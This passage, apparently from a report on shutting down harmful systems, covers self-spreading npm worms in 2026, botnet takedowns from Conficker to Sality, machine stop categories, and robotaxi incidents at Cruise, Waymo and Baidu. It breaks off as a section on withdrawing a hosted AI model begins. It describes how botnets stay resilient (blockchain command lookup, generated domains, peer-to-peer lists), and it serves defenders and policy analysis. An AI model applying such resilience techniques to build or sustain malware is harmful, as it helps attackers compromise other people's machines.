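A second version of the worm appeared in November. According to CyberScoop, attackers began uploading infected packages on a Friday, and a researcher at Aikido Security found them about two days later, late on Sunday. The worm infected almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories on GitHub, and it was still spreading when CyberScoop published its report.

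### ChainDrop, 4 August 2026

Similar worms kept appearing in 2026. On 11 May one group published 84 infected files in 42 packages within six minutes, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The next day the worm's source code became public and other attackers began to copy it.

The best-documented of these outbreaks is ChainDrop. It began when an attacker took over the GitHub account of a developer whose packages had hundreds of millions of weekly downloads. The attacker used the developer's normal release process, so the infected versions carried valid certificates of origin. Most of the times below come from *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis by the security company StepSecurity, and the time of the first alert comes from Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026).

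| UTC | Time since first package | What happened |
|---|---:|---|
| 09:35 | 0 | The attacker published the first infected package |
| 09:38 | 3 min | The worm began infecting other developers' packages |
| 09:39 | 4 min | Elastic's automatic monitoring raised an alert |
| 10:17 | 43 min | Someone posted the first public warning |
| 10:39 | 1 h 4 min | npm began removing infected versions |
| 13:20 | 3 h 45 min | StepSecurity had counted 444 infected packages |
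| 18:10 | 8 h 35 min | At least two packages still offered an infected version by default |

Detection was much faster than in November 2025, but the alert went to a security company that could not remove packages from npm. npm removed the first package an hour later. By then the worm was spreading through the accounts of large software companies, one of which accounted for 141 packages. The worm infected 433 packages by itself, and it published more than 340 of them in or after the minute when npm made its first removal. For at least two and a half hours, the worm added packages faster than npm removed them.

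npm could in principle have stopped the spread by pausing all new uploads. That would also have blocked thousands of unrelated developers, as well as the clean versions that the affected developers needed to publish. Pausing only accounts that suddenly released dozens of packages would have been less disruptive, but some companies do this legitimately.

The final number of infected packages is unclear. SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack* gives more than 2,200 infected versions, while the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives more than 1,300 and describes the attack as still active on 6 August. Corgea (2026), a security company that compared the published lists, found no settled total and explains that the counts differ because researchers made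 them at different times, while the worm was adding packages and npm was removing them.

Removing the infected packages from the registry also does not remove the worm from developers' computers. ChainDrop left files in their project folders that could restart it later, and the credentials it stole kept working until their owners cancelled them. A security researcher quoted in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) advised companies to treat any installation as a possible theft of credentials, even if they never used the package.

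Cancelling stolen credentials is normally the first step after such a theft, but Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warned that with ChainDrop it could trigger a further attack. Likhith describes a hidden program that watches for the cancellation of a stolen GitHub token, and advises removing the program before cancelling the token. Unit 42 (2026) found the installer for such a program in its sample, but no instruction that would run it. The danger may have been smaller than the warnings suggested, or other samples may have behaved differently. Checking for the program first is sensible if it takes a few minutes, but a longer delay is risky because the worm can use a working token to infect more packages.

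The infected computers also remained under the attacker's control. WannaCry's check used a domain name written into the program, which defenders could register. ChainDrop's copies instead look up their operator's current address on Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company can edit or shut down. Late on 4 August, the operator changed that address with a single transaction, without having to update any copies. Unit 42 saw infected machines on four continents contact the new address within about 19 hours. An operator who can respond this way is also the main obstacle to taking down a botnet.

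ChainDrop stops if the computer's language is set to Russian, but defenders could not use this as a kill switch because they would have to change the setting separately on every computer. WannaCry's check worked as a kill switch because every copy contacted the same public address, which anybody could register.

### Waiting before installing

GitHub has since tried to slow such worms. It says its automatic package updater now waits until a new version is three days old, although security fixes still go through at once. Security companies noticed ChainDrop within minutes and the November 2025 worm within about two days, so a three-day wait would probably have kept both out of most automatic updates. The wait does not protect a developer who installs the newest version by hand.

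The registry also holds each new package for five to fifteen minutes while software scans it for malicious code. Even when the scan misses a worm, the delay slows each round of copying. But scanning alone is unreliable. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reports that the scanner missed a worm in four packages that attackers uploaded in September 2026, though researchers had documented the worm months earlier.

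Later that month another worm spread simultaneously through npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for Python. Antipov (2026), in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, reports that it ran when someone used the infected code, rather than during installation. Checks that look only at installation scripts would miss it. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, argues that such attacks have become ordinary.

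A waiting period works only if someone finds the worm before the period ends. If developers rely on early users to discover problems and everyone waits three days, the discovery also comes three days later. Automatic monitoring avoids this delay because it doesn't depend on early users. Elastic's alert about ChainDrop came 38 minutes before the first public warning. But an alert protects other people only if it reaches someone who can remove the package.

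## Taking down botnets whose operators fight back

Botnet operators work hard to keep the kind of control that ChainDrop's operator had, because they make money from the infected machines. They use these machines, or rent them to other criminals, to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic. If defenders block one way of reaching the machines, the operator usually builds another.

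Defenders can take down a botnet by cutting the operator off from the infected machines or by removing the program from them. Most takedowns only cut the operator off, which is quicker and changes nothing on other people's computers. Doing so stops attacks that need new commands, such as floods of traffic. But the program stays installed and keeps doing anything that doesn't need commands, including copying itself to more machines.

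### How infected machines get their orders

In the simplest botnets, the malware contains the address of a command server. Defenders can cut off the whole network by seizing that server or taking over its domain name, so operators tend to spread control over many servers in several countries.

Other programs calculate a new list of domain names each day. The operator runs the same calculation and registers one of the names, and the infected machines try names until they reach the registered one. Seizing the current server achieves little, because the machines will try new names the next day. But defenders who analyse the program can also calculate all the future names. They can ask the registries, which manage endings such as .com, to block the names, or they can register the names themselves and point them at a sinkhole. National response teams receive the sinkhole's log of internet addresses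 so they can organise the clean-up, according to NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre.

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server. Each machine keeps a list of other infected machines and passes orders along. Defenders can join the network with machines of their own and gradually replace the entries on those lists with the addresses of sinkholes.

Once infected machines are contacting the defenders, the defenders may be able to send them an uninstall command, depending on how the malware checks commands. Conficker, a Windows worm from 2008, accepted only files with a valid digital signature, which nobody could produce without a secret key. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, presumes that only the worm's authors had the key. Defenders who took over Conficker's domain names could therefore count the infected machines but not clean them.

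### Conficker and the race for domain names

Defenders had tried blocking domain names shortly before Conficker appeared. In late 2008, a takedown at a hosting facility cut off the servers of Srizbi, a large spam botnet. The security company FireEye registered the domains that the infected machines tried next. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that this worked for about two weeks. FireEye could not afford to continue, and Srizbi's operators regained control.

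Conficker began spreading on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. It checked 250 new domain names a day for instructions, and a second version in December added another list. At first researchers bought the names themselves. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) explains that registering 500 names a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily, indefinitely. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, then waived its fees, and registries began blocking the names in bulk. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had secured every name for the next ten days.

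Conficker's authors responded within weeks. In late February, researchers found a new version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, spread across more than 100 domain endings, most of them run by national registries. The group had less than three weeks to get these registries to cooperate, and according to Piscitello some would not block names without a court order. The authors began moving machines to the new version on 5 March. The group failed to register one name on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more machines upgraded. In all, the authors moved nearly a million machines.

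Each copy of the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day. If defenders missed a single name and the operator registered it, about 1% of the machines would find it that day. If the operator held k names, the share of machines that would find at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − k/50,000)^500

With ten names, the operator could reach about 10% of the botnet in a day, and with 100, about 63%. Defenders could therefore block 99.8% of the names and the operator could still reach most of the botnet. The new version could also pass updates directly from one machine to another, which blocking names did not prevent.

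In April 2009 the operators used the machines they had regained to install a spam program and fake anti-virus software, but the group held on to most of the botnet. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) describes more than 300 organisations still at work that November, with 110 registries helping to block or register 50,000 domain names every day. They had to do this work because the operators had changed one version of their program.

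The Rendon Group concluded that the effort largely succeeded after interviewing 15 participants, who also reviewed the draft. The participants regarded the clean-up as their biggest failure. A year after the worm first appeared, between 5 and 13 million machines were still infected with one of its two early versions.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's logs to track the clean-up in 62 countries. In most of them, the number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group began cutting off the operators. The worm could spread without commands from its operators, and until then it infected machines faster than owners cleaned them. Afterwards the number fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, half the infections disappear in about a year and a half, but removing 99% takes almost ten years.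 Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Several countries had set up national centres to warn owners through their internet providers. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the clean-up rate, though with so few centres they could have missed a modest one. Two North American providers told them that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. Some providers may also have thought a botnet without an operator was harmless. But about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a program that steals bank logins, also appeared in Conficker's logs, or 6% when the logs were compared day by day to reduce errors from changing addresses.

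Some of these infections will probably last as long as the machines do. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post by a specialist in industrial security, describes old Windows computers in factories and other essential facilities. Companies that monitor these networks for the first time in years often find between 10 and 70 different worms. They cannot simply update the computers, which are too old for modern security software and too important to switch off.

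### Operators who came back

*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, describes GameOver Zeus as a peer-to-peer botnet that fell back on generated domain names if its machines lost touch with one another. The FBI estimated that it had between 500,000 and a million machines. Defenders had to cut off the peer-to-peer links and the generated domains at the same time. Police and security companies did so over a weekend and announced it on 2 June 2014. Less than six weeks later, researchers found a new version that had dropped the peer-to-peer links and relied on generated names. Asghari and colleagues called the operation a "tug of war" rather than a definitive takedown.

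The attempt to shut down the TrickBot botnet in October 2020 never fully cut its operators off from the infected computers. TrickBot stole passwords and let ransomware gangs into company networks. Microsoft obtained a US court order and asked hosting companies around the world to disable the botnet's command servers. By 18 October they had disabled 62 of the original 69 servers and 58 of the 59 that the operators tried to add, or 94% of the total. The operators kept TrickBot running until early 2022.

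An infected machine needs only one working server to get orders, so defenders cut off a smaller share of the machines than of the servers. Suppose each machine has a list of 20 server addresses, and defenders disable 94% of the servers at random. The chance that all 20 servers on a machine's list are down is 0.94^20, or about 29%. The other 71% of machines could still get orders, and the operator could send them a new list.

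Lumma, a program that criminals rented to steal passwords, came back within weeks of a takedown. Microsoft counted more than 394,000 infected Windows machines between mid-March and mid-May 2025. On 19 May, the US government seized two of the domains that customers used to log in. The operators announced three replacements the next day, and the government seized those a day later. Microsoft and its partners seized or blocked about 2,300 other domains. By July, the security company Trend Micro was reporting that attacks had nearly returned to their earlier level.

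In June 2026, European police acted against StealC, a similar program, and two other programs (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Five months later, police announced another operation that again included StealC among its targets (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*).

### Uninstall commands

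Deleting the malicious program from infected machines leaves the operator fewer machines to retake. Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. On 27 January 2021, police in eight countries announced that they had taken control of its servers. They used the servers to send infected machines an update that made them connect only to police servers and was set to delete Emotet on 25 April. The update did not remove other malicious programs that Emotet had installed, but the delay gave companies three months to look for them.

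Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, less than ten months after the seizure. Its operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, a botnet that had survived its own takedown. TrickBot installed new copies of Emotet on machines it already controlled.

In August 2023 the FBI redirected Qakbot's traffic to its own servers, which sent an uninstaller to the machines that connected. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected machines, over 200,000 of them in the United States. Microsoft saw a new Qakbot email campaign on 11 December, less than four months later. As with Emotet, the operators were still free and could start again with new victims.

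An uninstall command also leaves the original weakness in place. Mozi infected routers, video recorders and other household devices through weak passwords and old flaws. In late 2023 someone sent its machines a replacement file that removed the program and shut down their network activity. Nobody knows who did it, though Mozi's creators and the Chinese authorities are the main suspects. Mohammed and colleagues monitored Mozi for ten months in 2025 and found an average of about 12,500 infected addresses a day, although many people had described the 2023 shutdown as a complete takedown. An earlier study had found about 17,000 in 2022, before the command. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but Mozi was still infecting enough unprotected devices to sustain itself without an operator.

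### Permission to clean a stranger's computer

An uninstall command runs on a computer whose owner has not agreed to it. In the United States and many other countries, that can be the same crime as infecting the computer, even if the sender means well. A security company that controls a sinkhole may therefore be able to clean thousands of machines but have no legal right to.

PlugX shows how long it can take to get permission. Hackers working for the Chinese government used the program to spy on computers, and one version spread through USB sticks. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought, for $7, an internet address that this version contacted for instructions. Tens of thousands of infected machines connected to it every day, and PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia did not send the command on its own authority, but offered to help national governments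 clean the machines in their own countries.

The FBI tested the command and obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, about 11 months after Sekoia took over the address. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. The Justice Department announced the operation on 14 January. The command did not clean infected USB sticks, which could reinfect some of these computers.

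American judges could not easily have authorised such an operation before December 2016, because they could generally issue search warrants only for their own district. A change to the federal rules now lets one judge approve remote access to infected computers in five or more districts. Critics, including Senator Ron Wyden, objected that this lets the government break into crime victims' computers. Supporters can answer that most victims don't know about the infection and that their machines are harming others. With a warrant, the government must at least describe the command to a judge in advance and tell the owners afterwards. American warrants don't apply abroad, so French and American authorities cleaned PlugX machines separately.

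Defenders need less authority to cut off a botnet's operator from the infected machines than to clean the machines. A court can order an American registry to hand over a domain name, and companies can request such an order themselves. In the TrickBot case, Microsoft argued partly that the operators were infringing its copyright by misusing its code. The Conficker Working Group often didn't need a court because most registries agreed to block the domain names on its list. This sometimes shut down legitimate websites whose names were on the list. The Rendon Group found few such errors and reports that the Working Group quickly restored the sites, but the sites' owners had no judge to appeal to.

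### Aisuru, Kimwolf and Sality, 2026

The largest takedown of 2026, by number of machines, came on 19 March. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes an operation against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mostly equipment such as webcams, video recorders and routers. Their operators had issued more than 316,000 attack commands, and some attacks reached about 30 terabits a second, a record.

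American investigators used warrants to seize domain names and virtual servers, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the botnets' suspected operators. Akamai, one of about 20 companies and organisations that helped, had been working on the case with its partners since late 2025.

The operators had also been preparing. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 (2026) discovered a new version of Kimwolf on 3 February, more than six weeks before the seizures. It had a backup channel through Tor, which hides a server's location. Unit 42 considers this a direct response to attempts in December 2025 to take down Kimwolf's servers. Like ChainDrop, the new version normally finds its command server through the Ethereum blockchain, so investigators have no domain record to seize (CyberScoop, *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*).

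Police arrested a Canadian man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf, but the new version was still active in August. CyberScoop adds that it is unclear whether the same people were behind it. The command servers are ordinary machines that somebody could switch off, but researchers traced them to Russia, where an American warrant has no force. Other operators are taking similar precautions. Glassworm, a botnet aimed at software developers, had four command channels, including one on another blockchain, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*.

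Sality was much smaller, with just over 15,000 machines, but harder to disrupt. It had run since 2003 and used peer-to-peer links. The Record reports that a CrowdStrike researcher called the operation against Sality the most complex botnet takeover the company had conducted. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how the company cut off the operator on 31 August.

Each Sality machine checked every 40 minutes whether the machines on its list were still online, and eventually dropped those that had stopped answering. It accepted any machine that replied correctly as a new contact, without checking who ran it. CrowdStrike used these checks to remove genuine entries and insert its own sinkholes. It began with the machines that anyone on the internet could reach, since these passed orders to the rest. Most of the others sat behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to contact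 a sinkhole before it could empty their lists. The U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* adds that American agents seized related domains, and that authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

CrowdStrike did not remove the malware. Sality accepted new programs only if they carried the operator's signature, which probably ruled out an uninstall command. For eight years it had mainly installed a program that detects when a user copies a cryptocurrency address and replaces it with the operator's. CrowdStrike warns that malware already on the machines remains active, so this theft can continue until the owners clean them. Sality also spreads without its operator's help, by attaching itself to other files.

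### Whether takedowns last

The table compares the cases. A dash means there is no reliable figure. "Cleaned" refers only to machines from which defenders removed the program remotely.

| Takedown | Preparation | Time to cut control | Machines cleaned | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, never complete | None | Operators regained almost a million machines from March |
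| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | — | A weekend | None | Under 6 weeks |
| TrickBot, 2020 | — | 94% of servers in about a week | None | Never fully cut off |
| Emotet, 2021 | About 2½ years | Days | Not known; 1.6 million infected in the previous 10 months | Under 10 months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | — | Days | Not known; FBI identified 700,000 | Under 4 months |
| PlugX, 2023–2025 | 11 months from sinkhole to first US warrant | At once, by taking over the address | About 4,258 in the US | None known for this version |
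| Lumma, 2025 | — | About 3 days | None | Weeks |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf and others, March 2026 | Several months | A day, for the older versions | None announced | New Kimwolf version was already running |
| Sality, August 2026 | — | Gradual, from 31 August | None | — |

Sceptics can point to the last column, which shows that most of these botnets came back. Operators also learned from each attempt. Piscitello concluded from Conficker that blocking domain names does not scale, because an operator can add names and registries more easily than defenders can respond. Traces of old botnets also turn up long after a takedown. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) reports Moobot activity two years after a court-approved operation against it.

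Even if a botnet disappears, a rival may take its place. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf's spread slowed somewhat after a security company revealed in January how the botnet infected devices. Several other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices.

Even a temporary takedown puts a botnet out of action for a while. If each takedown keeps it off for a time d, and defenders then need a time p to prepare the next, the botnet is off for a fraction d/(d + p) of the time. Emotet was off for about 9.6 months, and German police had started their investigation about 30 months before the seizure. If that cycle repeated, Emotet would be off about 24% of the time, or about 62% if police could prepare the next takedown in six months. If each takedown lasted only two weeks, as Srizbi's interruption did, a botnet would be off just 7% of the time even with six months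 of preparation. These figures overstate the benefit if customers move to another botnet in the meantime, and understate it if the operator comes back with fewer machines.

Takedowns also force operators to find new servers, rewrite their programs and infect new victims. Conficker's operators lost most of a botnet of several million machines and eventually abandoned it. The takedown counts as a success even though the worm is still on old computers, because most of the harm people feared depended on the operators' orders.

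It is much harder to show that takedowns reduce cybercrime overall. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) counted 14,952 botnet command servers in the first half of 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. The March operation may have contributed to the drop, but so may many other things. Server counts are also a poor measure of botnet size, because one server can control ten machines or a million. Police usually announce how many servers they seized or passwords they recovered, but a count of attacks for several months before and after a takedown would be better evidence, especially if it included attacks by rival botnets.

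Arresting the operator may have a longer effect than disrupting the botnet. Pyotr Levashov ran the Storm botnet, then Waledac and then Kelihos before his arrest in 2017, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*. Disrupting one botnet left him free to build the next. But an arrest is less useful when other people have the botnet's code, and many operators live in countries that will not extradite them.

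## When stopping does harm of its own

Stopping a system can do harm if it is carrying passengers or holding up a load at the time. Designers of such systems have to decide beforehand what condition the system should end in, which is called its safe state. Police who cut off a botnet rarely have to worry about interrupting its work, because that work is criminal.

### Three ways to stop a machine

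IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The definitions below follow a JVL motor manual, and the last column follows *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor.

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards | Allowed in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Off | Yes |
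| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a halt | On | No |

A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, is the simplest, but a heavy saw blade keeps turning and its motor can no longer brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the area while a machine coasts down. An electromagnet holding a steel beam would drop it when the power went off. A category 1 stop uses the power to slow the machine before switching it off, but it relies on the controls, which may be what failed. A category 2 stop leaves the machine powered and ready to resume, which suits a pause in production but means the machine could start moving again by mistake.

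According to Schneider Electric, the choice among these depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, so the designer makes it in advance rather than leaving it to the person who presses the button.

Software can be stopped in similar ways. Cutting a server's power resembles a category 0 stop and can leave a file half written. A program can instead finish or undo its current task before it shuts down, as in category 1, or pause and stay in memory, as in category 2. With robotaxis, the same choice arises in traffic, with people in and around the car.

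### Cruise, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the timing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from investigations that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
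|---:|---|
| 0 | The software classed the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and saw it already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detected that a wheel was slipping and began another stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

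Cruise's software estimated how serious a collision was and chose a response to match. A frontal collision with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop. But the laser sensors could barely detect the pedestrian just before the impact, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore chose the milder response for a side impact, which was to pull over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognising this. The system had followed its design using wrong information. The engineering firm Exponent, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, found no broken hardware and no software malfunction.

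The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces crash risk, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. Pulling over protects a car from being hit from behind, but it can't help someone trapped underneath it.

Koopman and Exponent disagree on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian, but both fault it for driving on afterward. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated first. Koopman thinks the taxi, which waited a twentieth of a second before driving on, should have needed approval from remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for approval would have prevented the dragging entirely.

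Stopping the rest of the fleet took more than three weeks, during which other Cruise taxis could have made the same mistake. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, though Cruise could still test cars with a human at the wheel. On 27 October Cruise told the federal road-safety regulator that it was pausing driverless operations everywhere. It filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems on 2 November, and the regulator published the recall on 7 November.

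More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise relied on a video played over a poor internet connection to show the dragging, and did not mention it aloud. The DMV heard about it from another agency, received its own copy of the full video on about 13 October, and suspended the permit 11 days later.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, found no proof that employees had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

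### Waymo, 20 December 2025

Waymo's taxis did wait for human approval, and this caused a different kind of trouble. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks remote staff for confirmation and waits for their answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

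Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and cars waited at intersections for replies. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

A small shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose cars send 12 requests a minute and remote staff can answer 10. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 11 minutes. If new requests then drop to eight a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 55 minutes. These numbers are hypothetical because, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote staff it has for each car.

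Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars resumed driving on their own after more than 96% of these stops, and ordinary traffic caused some of the stops. SFCTA wrongly describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it confused stops with cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

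Most of the documented harm fell on people outside the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Other Waymo cars obstructed fire engines at two fires, including the one at the substation. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo later said the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline. Dispatchers had a similar problem on 8 June 2025, when they spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

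The city received reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending a ride service prevents new trips, but the cars stay on the road until they park or someone removes them. The city cautions that its staff were too busy to record every incident and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

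Waiting for a human is a sensible rule after a crash with a pedestrian, because such crashes are rare and somebody is usually free to answer. In a blackout, hundreds of cars may need an answer at about the same time. Each may be in a safe state while it waits at an intersection, but together they can block a city. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving them in a particular order. Software that treats each car separately may not be able to find that order.

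Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should speed up detection. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for help less often. Fewer cars will get stuck, but cars will cross more dark intersections without a human check.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu under the name Apollo Go stopped in the road on the same evening in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m. The police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

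When Baidu's robotaxis stopped during an outage in Wuhan, one passenger sat for nearly two hours in the middle of a ring road while trucks sped past on both sides. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnects him. Passengers could open the doors, but some hesitated to get out. Police reported no injuries, though Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

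No single rule would have been right for both the Cruise taxi, which moved when it should have stayed still, and the Apollo Go cars, which stayed where they endangered their passengers and other drivers.

### Who decides what is safe

Cruise and Waymo chose their own safe states. The public version of Exponent's report redacts Cruise's criteria for where a car may pull over. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment. After the power outage, it said it was refining them to match the current size of its fleet. Much of the harm from those checks fell on ambulance crews and bus passengers, who had little part in designing them.

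San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local emergency services and test the plans with them, on the road if the city asks. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety issue requiring new rules, because its cars handled most dark signals correctly and it had already made improvements.

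The company knows its cars best, but it can't directly see where an ambulance needs to go. That is a good reason to involve the city before an emergency, even if the company designs how the cars stop. The plan also has to cover work in progress. A passenger halfway through a trip needs a safe place to get out, just as a customer cut off from an AI model may need time to save work or switch to another system.

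### Slow, restrict, suspend or stop

Operators and regulators can respond in steps, by slowing a system down, barring it from certain places or tasks, suspending the service, or stopping everything. The main argument for responding in steps is that milder measures do less harm, so people should be willing to take them earlier and on weaker evidence. Operators who can only shut everything down may wait until they are certain.

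On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it to carry passengers on ordinary streets, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV acted after three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and it also cited an incident involving highway patrol vehicles. Waymo voluntarily paused freeway trips in other states.

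But a mild step can delay a stronger one. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV had already imposed a restriction, and Waymo had made corrections, after similar incidents on 18 May. Almost six months later, its cars were still entering construction zones. Before the October 2023 crash, the DMV had likewise asked Cruise to scale back after a collision with a fire truck. Running fewer cars reduces accidents without fixing the flaws in the cars that remain.

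Having more options also takes up time, because someone has to choose among them. Suppose a full stop would do harm S and a restriction would do less harm, R. The restriction has a probability p of being enough, and if staff can see that it is not, they order a full stop instead. If the system does harm h each minute and the choice takes d extra minutes, having the milder option is worthwhile only when

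h × d < p × (S − R)

If a full stop costs $300,000, a restriction costs $60,000 and p is one half, the right-hand side is $120,000. Staff can then spend up to 12 minutes choosing if the harm is $10,000 a minute, but only about 0.7 seconds if it is $10 million a minute, as at Knight Capital. The formula overstates the case for the milder option, because in practice staff may have to try it and wait to find out whether it works.

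Software can choose almost instantly, but each extra level of response is another chance to choose wrongly. Cruise's taxi chose between an emergency stop and pulling over without delay, but it had misclassified the collision, so it pulled over and dragged the pedestrian.

Waymo was able to begin its shutdown early when a storm hit the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, then paused service at about 11 a.m. At least two cars still got stuck, and one blocked a flooded intersection. Having fewer cars on the road probably limited the disruption, though nobody can say how many would have stalled otherwise.

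Operators can save time by agreeing on the steps beforehand and tying each to a measurement, as American stock exchanges do with trading halts. They can also set a deadline after which the next step starts automatically if the milder one hasn't worked. For robotaxis, that next step would need to include moving the cars out of the way, since a hundred cars stopping wherever they are could recreate the situation in Wuhan.

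## Withdrawing a hosted AI model

People use a hosted AI model only by sending it requests, so its developer can cut them all off by refusing to answer, whereas a robotaxi company has to get every car to a safe place. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two of its models, and the public lost access to them about four and a half hours later.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

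A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so operators split each copy of the model across several chips and run many copies in data centres. Requests come from the developer's own apps and from customers' software, which connects through an application programming interface (API). Each request first reaches a gateway, a program that checks the user's account, identifies the requested model and passes the request to a copy with spare capacity.

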